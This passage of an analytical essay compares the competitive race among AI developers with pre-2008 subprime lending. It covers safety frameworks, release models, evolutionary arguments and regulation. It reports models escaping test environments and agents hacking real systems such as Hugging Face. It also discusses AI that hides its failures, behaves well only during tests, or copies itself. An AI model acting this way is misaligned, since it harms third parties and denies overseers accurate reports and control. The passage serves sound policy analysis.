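OpenAI's clause would be safer than Countrywide's policy of matching any competitor's loan, because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than its rivals'. Two developers that both followed this rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. Google DeepMind's comparisons with rivals are closer to Countrywide's policy in their danger of combining risks. In principle, the company could compare its misuse filters with one rival's and its security with another's,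 and end up with each rival's weaker safeguard. It also considers how well its safeguards work, so this need not happen.

All these clauses concern what a company might do in the future. According to Anthropic's July policy, no developer had yet paused to add safeguards while others moved ahead without them. Williams and Freund point out that the February rewrite did not lower any existing protections. The frameworks are good evidence that competition weakened Anthropic's promises, since the company gave competition as its reason. But they don't show that competition weakened the safeguards on any particular model.

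Anthropic also had reasons to change its policy that were unrelated to its rivals. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that no one could yet achieve the very highest level of security. Some Irish banks rewrote their lending policies after exceptions had become routine, whereas Anthropic changed its policy before it needed an exception. This was more honest, but it also spared the company the embarrassment of breaking its old promise.

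Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, mainly because the new risk reports also cover models the company uses only internally. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, describing the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else has done so first.

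### Shorter tests and quicker releases

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was improving its models more often and had built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence". It said experts would continue to carry out slower, deeper examinations. The company was then facing criticism for compressing its safety tests and for releasing its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Under its safety framework, OpenAI promises to publish findings only for frontier models.

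Automated tests may catch as much as slower ones, or they may miss dangers that a person would notice. When the American bank in Agarwal and Ben-David's study began rewarding loan officers for volume and speed, the officers relied more on credit scores and less on their own judgment, and defaults rose. But OpenAI attributed the faster pace to technical progress, which would give a company a reason to test more quickly even if it had no rivals.

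A more serious case came in the summer of 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from several companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. In August, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, but in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which people in the industry hailed as a generational leap. Either the pause covered other work or OpenAI was satisfied with the fix. We can't tell from the order of events whether competition hurried the release.

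The mortgage studies could compare lenders because events like the 2004 exemption of national banks put pressure on some and not on others. These AI cases offer no such comparison. They show companies moving fast in a competitive market, but any of them might have moved as fast without rivals.

### Whether the least careful developers grew fastest

If weak safeguards helped AI developers grow as loose lending standards helped subprime lenders, the developers with the weakest safeguards should have gained the most business. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the largest independent comparison of safety practices. In its 2025 editions, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI and Meta each received a D.

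Anthropic also grew faster than its main rival that year. By the companies' own figures, its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion, while OpenAI's rose from about $6 billion to more than $20 billion. OpenAI still added more revenue in dollars, and a small company can multiply its revenue more easily than a large one. xAI earned far less than either. One year of revenue from a few companies is too little evidence to settle the question, but it gives no sign that customers rewarded the least careful developers.

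High grades don't necessarily mean strong safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and its transparency as the best in the industry, but finds that developers' frameworks in general have "weak teeth". It also recommends that Anthropic reverse changes it made in the February rewrite.

A developer can also earn a good safety grade and still push its rivals to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread because employees and customers prefer them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for a leading company,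 and that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic therefore leads its competitors into two races, one towards better safety and one towards AI far beyond human ability. If Mowshowitz is right, the trait that spreads through companies' growth may be speed, which safety grades hardly measure.

### What leaders and staff said in autumn 2026

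In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who wanted governments or other outsiders to slow everyone down, because they thought they could not safely slow down alone. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made similar remarks earlier in the year.

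Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that week and accused the company and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to prevent this. Several other prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the following months. Such departures could leave a company with less cautious staff, as happened at some banks, though Coxon left by choice and Hubinger stayed.

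For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke in November to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

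Charles Prince of Citigroup similarly said that his bank could not stay out of buyout lending alone, and that he had asked regulators to restrain everyone. The AI leaders' statements are better evidence than his in one respect, because they made them before any disaster. But a company that says it cannot slow down alone also has an excuse for not trying. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, noted that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to oppose mandatory outside audits.

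Some governments feel the same pressure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

### Companies that held back

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

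Amodei described the delays as costly but gave no figure. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The case counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, since Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to wait. However, six weeks is short, and Anthropic was among the leaders. A similar delay by a company struggling to catch up would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, whereas investors had complained when Toronto-Dominion and Hudson City held back before 2008. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors accept caution, and some may have bought shares because they thought the delay meant the model was very powerful.

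Anthropic also proposed an industry-wide rule under which a company with a significantly more powerful model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. On its own, Anthropic would try waiting only 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more cautious the company thinks it could be if its rivals had to wait too, though it may also have wanted to start with a small trial.

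Both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their most powerful models from the public, according to Mills. A developer that does this gives up sales but can still use the model for its own research, so it does not necessarily fall behind. Withholding a model does not remove the danger, as Anthropic told Mills.

### A model of racing for AGI

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from the same conflict, assuming that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the model, putting more resources into speed gives a firm a better chance of building AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Putting more into safety lowers the risk that the firm's AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the system. A catastrophe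 harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

A simplified example, which leaves out the time it takes to reach AGI, shows how the number of firms matters. Let r be the chance that a firm's AGI would cause a catastrophe. A firm that moves resources from safety to speed raises r, and its chance of winning the race is its own r divided by the sum of all the firms' r. Winning safely is worth 100, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. Firm i's expected payoff is then

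100 × (rᵢ / Σr) × (1 − rᵢ) − 100 × (Σr² / Σr)

The last fraction is the overall chance of a catastrophe. If there are n identical firms and each does the best it can given the others' choices, setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (n − 1) / (3n − 1)

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff of a firm that quits while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
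| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −31 |

With more than three firms, all would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each does better by racing than by quitting. A firm that quits gives up its chance of the prize but still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar threshold in the number of firms in their fuller model. This incentive to race could explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology.

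A firm that commits to taking less risk can make catastrophe less likely if its rivals believe it. Suppose one of two firms commits to an r of 10 percent instead of 20. The other's best response is to lower its r to about 15.5 percent, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 percent. The cautious firm wins the race only 39 percent of the time, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 20 to 22, while its rival's rises from 20 to 38. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to make the commitment.

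This result is relevant to Anthropic's rewrite, which dropped a promise to pause. An unconditional promise might have encouraged rivals to slow down, but the old one had an escape clause, so rivals had little reason to rely on it even before the change.

The model supports several policies, each only in some circumstances:

- Fewer firms would mean less of the industry's resources going to speed.
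- Limits on computing power or other resources reduce the risk if there are many firms. If there are few, they can increase it, because firms with more resources would also spend more on safety.
- Binding commitments can leave every firm better off. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Bueno de Mesquita's suggestion that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.
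- A cautious public project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

The argument for fewer firms resembles the charter-value theory of banking, in which a bank that expects large future profits has more to lose by gambling. Both have the same weakness in practice, since a few firms can still compete fiercely, as Ireland's banks did. The model also assumes that firms understand the danger. Most of the bankers in Nyberg's investigation said they had not understood it, and a developer that underestimates the risk might race even with only one rival.

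### When to release a model

A second model, from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), covers the decision to release a finished product. Two firms each choose whether to release an AI system now or to test it first and decide later. The system may be unsafe, and tests give only imperfect warning. Releasing it reveals whether it is safe, but an unsafe system harms society and the firm pays for only part of the damage. A firm that releases before its rival gains a larger market share.

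Competition can then make both firms release too early, even when each would earn more if both waited. Suppose a firm's expected profits are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits and tests | 10 | 3 |
| Firm releases now | 9 | 6 |

A firm that expects its rival to wait should also wait, because 10 is more than 9. If it expects the rival to release, it should release too, because 6 is more than 3. Fear that the other will release can therefore lead both firms to release early, even though both would do better if both waited. If releasing first were worth 12 instead of 9, both would release early whatever they expected of each other.

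Two firms are more likely to race to release early when their systems are similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is likely to face a rival that already has many of the customers. But similarity can also make firms too slow to release, because each can learn from the other's experience. If tests are not very informative, each may wait for the other to go first.

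Choi and colleagues recommend making a firm liable for the same share of the harm as the share of the benefits it would receive from a safe system. Suppose a safe system would earn its developer $2 billion and give customers another $4 billion of benefits, while an unsafe one would cause $30 billion of harm. The developer would receive a third of the benefits, so it should pay for a third of the harm, or $10 billion. But liability alone may not stop a race between two firms, in which case governments would also have to reduce the advantage of being first or regulate releases directly.

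The two models differ most in what happens after something goes wrong. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, so an early release can be a useful experiment. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a developer cannot recall an AI model after someone has stolen it, or undo the damage after its agents have hacked another company.

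## How AI developers differ from lenders, and which lessons carry over

Dozens of specialist subprime lenders failed in the first half of 2007, but many other banks and mortgage companies stayed in business. Far fewer companies develop the most advanced AI. *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have about 88 percent of the market for the language models that businesses use.

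### Fewer firms and more expensive products

With so few AI developers, luck can easily outweigh selection. Suppose careless developers grow 5 percentage points a year faster than careful ones on average, but each company's growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. If there is one developer of each kind, the careless one has only a 57 percent chance of growing faster in a given year. With 100 of each, the careless group has a 96 percent chance of growing faster on average. Competition could therefore reward weak safeguards without leaving a clear pattern in the companies' growth, and a careless developer could grow faster for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

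A regulator can examine a handful of firms more thoroughly than hundreds, and a handful can more easily agree on common limits. But having few firms isn't enough to produce restraint, as Ireland's six banks showed.

A lender could match a rival's loan terms by rewriting its guidelines, but an AI developer needs chips, data centres and skilled researchers to match a rival's model. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle expected about $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026). A careless newcomer is therefore unlikely to become a leading developer as quickly as New Century became a leading subprime lender. But a company that already has a powerful model can shorten its tests as easily as a lender can stop checking incomes, so weak safeguards could still spread quickly among the leaders.

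The cost of all this equipment may add to the pressure to hurry. Judge (2026), who studies finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, writes of trillions of dollars of debt that AI revenues will have to service. A company that has borrowed $50 billion at 6 percent owes about $58 million in interest every week. Over a six-week delay, it would owe nearly $350 million, on top of any lost sales.

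### Measuring safety

A bank's leverage is calculated from two numbers in its accounts, so regulators can set a limit and check it, though they may disagree about which assets to count. AI developers have no agreed measure of safety. They test their models and record how often something goes wrong, which works well for common faults but badly for rare ones.

If a model fails dangerously with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that n independent tests will reveal at least one failure is

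1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously each time it is used. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has a 1 percent chance of seeing such a failure, and would need about 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance. If customers then use the model 100 million times, they will encounter about 100 dangerous failures.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) raise this problem in *Reply to Boudry* for complex AI systems, which people can judge only by how they behave. Skilled testers can improve their chances of finding failures by searching for them instead of sampling at random. Even so, a clean set of tests, like five good years at a bank, gives little information about tail risk. Regulators cannot yet set a simple limit on danger as they can on leverage, so AI rules have to rely more on judgement, which a company under pressure can more easily distort.

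### Who pays for a failure

Deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue let risky banks borrow cheaply. An AI developer's investors have no deposit insurance, which ought to make them more cautious. But, like a bank's owners, they can lose only what they put in. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth, and people with no stake in the company would bear the rest.

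Governments might also rescue AI companies for financial reasons. Epstein and Jarsulic (2026) argue in *No More Bailouts* that rescues have rewarded Wall Street for taking risks. They expect the problem to get worse, partly because AI-related firms make up such a large share of the stock market's value. Judge thinks a bailout of both AI and Wall Street would be so unpopular that it would probably destroy what remains of the Federal Reserve's independence. Such a rescue would cover the cost of building too many data centres. It would not help the victims of a dangerous model, but it would still favour companies that had expanded fast.

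Owners, creditors and taxpayers bore the banks' own loan losses, and the banking system survived. The damage to the wider economy was much larger. Naked Capitalism's *Easing Capital, Reviving Risk* (2026) quotes an estimate of $60 trillion to $200 trillion in lost world output, made when the largest global banks were worth about $1.2 trillion in total. So even in banking, the firms could not have paid for all the harm they helped cause. But economies recovered, and legislators could use the lessons of the crash to write new rules. An engineered epidemic, or an AI system that people could no longer control, might leave no chance to do either.

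Müller and colleagues therefore want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that similar caution held back nuclear power and a COVID vaccine, and that people died as a result. He accepts that a real risk of civilization collapsing would outweigh even enormous benefits, but doubts that the experts who predict it understand what it takes for a machine to have goals. Checks before release make most sense for harms that nobody could undo, while fixing faults as they appear is usually enough for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

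### What insiders believe and what customers want

Most of the Irish bankers in Nyberg's investigation said they had not expected a crash. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of causing a civilization-level catastrophe, according to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Better information might have restrained a banker who did not see the danger, but it will do less to restrain an executive who sees it and goes ahead because rivals would do so anyway. Warnings are therefore less useful for AI than they would have been in banking, and rules that bind all developers are more useful. The difference also means that such rules have some supporters inside the AI industry, whereas mortgage lenders lobbied against stricter rules.

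Safeguards can also help a product sell. *The Selfish Machine?* points out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines publicised their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. National and international regulation also made flying safer. The book's website gives two counterexamples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, yet both companies are still very large.

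Competition is more likely to improve AI models' reliability than their protection against misuse, because buyers have more reason to pay for safety when they are the ones at risk. Passengers have good reason to prefer a safe plane, but drivers gain little from cleaner air in someone else's town. Similarly, businesses will pay for an AI model that keeps their data private and follows their instructions. They have less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, especially if it sometimes blocks their own harmless requests. Competition may fail to protect even customers when there are few sellers. Boeing's victims were passengers, but airlines had few other manufacturers to turn to, and buyers of advanced AI have few alternatives too.

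### Selection among AI systems

So far the things competing have been companies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied evolutionary reasoning to the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, started from three conditions under which natural selection occurs:

- Individuals differ from one another. AI systems have different goals and abilities.
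- Later generations resemble earlier ones. Developers base new systems on old ones, or train them with similar methods and data.
- Some variants spread more than others. Companies copy and use some systems more widely than the rest.

Hendrycks argued that the AI systems that spread most will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The agents with the looser instruction have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy them. An agent deeply involved in a firm's daily work is also harder to switch off. As months pass without a visible mistake, companies check their agents less, and those that keep checking fall behind. Eventually AI systems design their own successors,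 and people lose control over which traits survive.

Hendrycks argued that competition has already eroded safety, citing the shift from programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to learning systems whose workings are hard to read. That shift shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it is not evidence that the newer systems seek power, and researchers would probably have preferred the better method even without rivals.

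The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that people will choose AI systems that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also suggested that people could shape an AI's incentives much as an employment contract shapes an employee's, and asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model.

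Users may choose a worse AI assistant because it hides its failures. Suppose one assistant fails at 10 tasks in 100 and admits every failure, while another fails at 12 and hides half of them. Users see 10 failures from the first and 6 from the second, so they choose the second. Its advantage lasts only until they discover the hidden failures, just as loose lending looked profitable until the losses came. The example supports Hendrycks's warning that selection can favour AI systems that merely appear useful, though hiding mistakes is very different from seizing power.

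Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domestic animals. Natural selection has made many wild animals selfish, but breeders have produced gentle dogs by choosing which dogs reproduce. Developers similarly choose which models to build and release, and can reject those that seem deceptive or power-seeking. Hendrycks had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a breeder under competitive pressure selects whatever competes best, and that an AI system might behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

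Boudry and Friederich answer that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection makes AI systems selfish, but it is less reassuring about safety because, as they acknowledge, training could produce a deceptive system in some other way. They also accept that breeders can deliberately produce dangerous animals and that military buyers may want dangerous AI.

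Both sides think that AI systems competing and copying themselves without human control would be very dangerous, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios in a paper that The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises. They say that even very simple digital organisms reliably evolve to cheat and deceive in ecosystem scenarios.

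Müller and colleagues differ from Boudry on how close AI is to evolving uncontrollably. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They note that this ability did not evolve, but that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start. Boudry thinks today's systems have no drives of their own, but he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators would need a measurable test of when a system has become capable of evolving.

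The banking case is direct evidence only about how companies behave. Mortgages do not copy themselves or resist cancellation, and people chose every loosening of their terms, so the case cannot show whether selection would make an AI system seek power. It is relevant to one step in Boudry and Friederich's argument, where they expect developers to keep selecting for safety in a competitive market, because many lenders loosened their loan terms even though they had complete control over them.

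### Rules that bind every competitor

Exempting national banks from state lending laws in 2004 led lenders still bound by those laws to loosen the terms the laws did not restrict, and banking groups made riskier loans through mortgage companies that regulators seldom examined. Both cases suggest that a rule should cover every competitor and be hard to evade by changing terms it does not restrict. Among the bank rules, the ability-to-repay rule comes closest to meeting both conditions.

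The main American laws and proposals for advanced AI stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
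| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | A new federal regulator, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions |

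California became the first state with a law specifically about the safety of frontier AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50. The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* requires them to write, publish and implement a framework, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The other two state laws, in New York and Illinois, are described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

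These laws apply to all the large developers, but each company still writes its own framework. A similar law would have made Countrywide publish its lending guidelines and follow them, but Countrywide could have complied while loosening them every year. Publication does let outsiders see a company loosening its rules, which might embarrass it into stopping or encourage rivals to loosen theirs. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue, so damage to the company's reputation probably matters more than the fine.

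The Illinois audits could make the frameworks harder to ignore. But Moody's and S&P stretched their own models to keep issuers' business, and auditors could face the same temptation if developers choose and pay them. A regulator could reduce that temptation by assigning the auditors.

The three federal proposals go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ from the 2004 exemption in leaving those state laws in place. The MONITOR Act comes closest to a common minimum because it would require approval before release, so a company could not release a model early just because a rival had. But that requirement would not by itself control what companies do with models they keep for their own research.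 American rules also have limited power over developers in China and other countries.

### Watching the fastest grower

Unusually fast loan growth often came before trouble at banks, as it did at Anglo Irish Bank. A bank supervisor could have used growth as a warning sign without knowing anything about the individual loans.

California and New York select companies by size instead. A developer with $60 million of revenue is below their threshold, but it would pass the threshold, with $540 million, if its revenue grew ninefold in a year, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Regulators might not look closely at such a company until its habits had formed. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing growth directly, since it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

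The evidence that fast growth warns of later trouble is weaker for AI developers than for banks. A bank that grows much faster than the economy usually has to accept weaker borrowers, while an AI company may grow because its product is better. Nobody has forty years of data linking developers' growth to later accidents. Growth still increases the harm a given fault can do, since a fault will occur about ten times as often if a model has ten times as many users. A regulator could also compare a company's growth with the effort it puts into safety. If a developer doubles the number of models it releases but keeps the same testing staff, each model gets half as much attention, even if the written safety framework stays the same.

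### Protecting people who object

Before the crash, several American firms removed people who had urged caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with powerful risk managers did better in the crash.

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to a regulator or their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. Employees who go to the press, as many of those who spoke up in late 2026 did, may have less protection.

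The larger gap is that people who are allowed to object may not have the power to stop anything. A whistleblower law would have helped Countrywide's chief risk officer, McMurray, take his warnings to a regulator, but Washington Mutual's regulator already knew of serious problems and still didn't force the bank to change. The banking study instead supports giving a senior safety officer enough rank and independence to delay a release. A law could require companies to appoint such an officer and to report publicly whenever an executive overrules them. Even that might not help at a company whose leaders see the danger but believe they have to hurry anyway.

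### A buffer against losses

A bank's capital protects others from its mistakes, including those its managers failed to foresee. According to the Bank for International Settlements, banks' equity has risen from 3.5 percent of their assets in 2011 to 6.1 percent, which lowers their average leverage (assets divided by equity) from about 29 to 16.

Banks and regulators tend to let loss-absorbing buffers shrink after a few quiet years. Six of the largest American banks ended 2025 with their smallest buffers relative to assets since at least 2022, according to *US G-Sibs ease off TLAC build as buffers plateau*. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the cuts in capital requirements regulators proposed in 2026 total about $42 billion for the largest banks.

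Mendonca and Baily propose adapting the rules on loss-absorbing debt to AI. Regulators would identify the AI providers, cloud companies and chip makers on which the financial system depends. These companies would have to show they have backup systems and that customers could switch to another supplier. Financial firms would face limits on how much they rely on one provider, and would have to test whether they could survive its failure.

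Redundancy helps only if the backups fail for different reasons. If two providers are each out of service 1 percent of the time, independently, both are out together 0.01 percent of the time. If they share the same flaw or the same chip supplier, both may be out together 1 percent of the time, and the second provides no extra protection. Mendonca and Baily also want tests for such shared failures. But their proposal is meant to keep banks running when an AI service stops, so it would not contain a model that is working well and helping someone carry out an attack.

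Liability comes closer to a capital rule for that kind of harm. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion, because it can't pay more than its assets. Requiring it to insure against the full $1 trillion would close the gap, if any insurer could bear such a loss. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties, but liability alone would not ensure that they could pay for the damage.

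No amount of money can undo a catastrophe, so the buffer has to work before the harm occurs. It could be a delay, like the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic proposed for a company with a clear lead. Regulators can check the length of a delay as easily as they check a bank's capital. Deciding how long is enough is much harder, because nobody can yet estimate the losses the delay is supposed to prevent.
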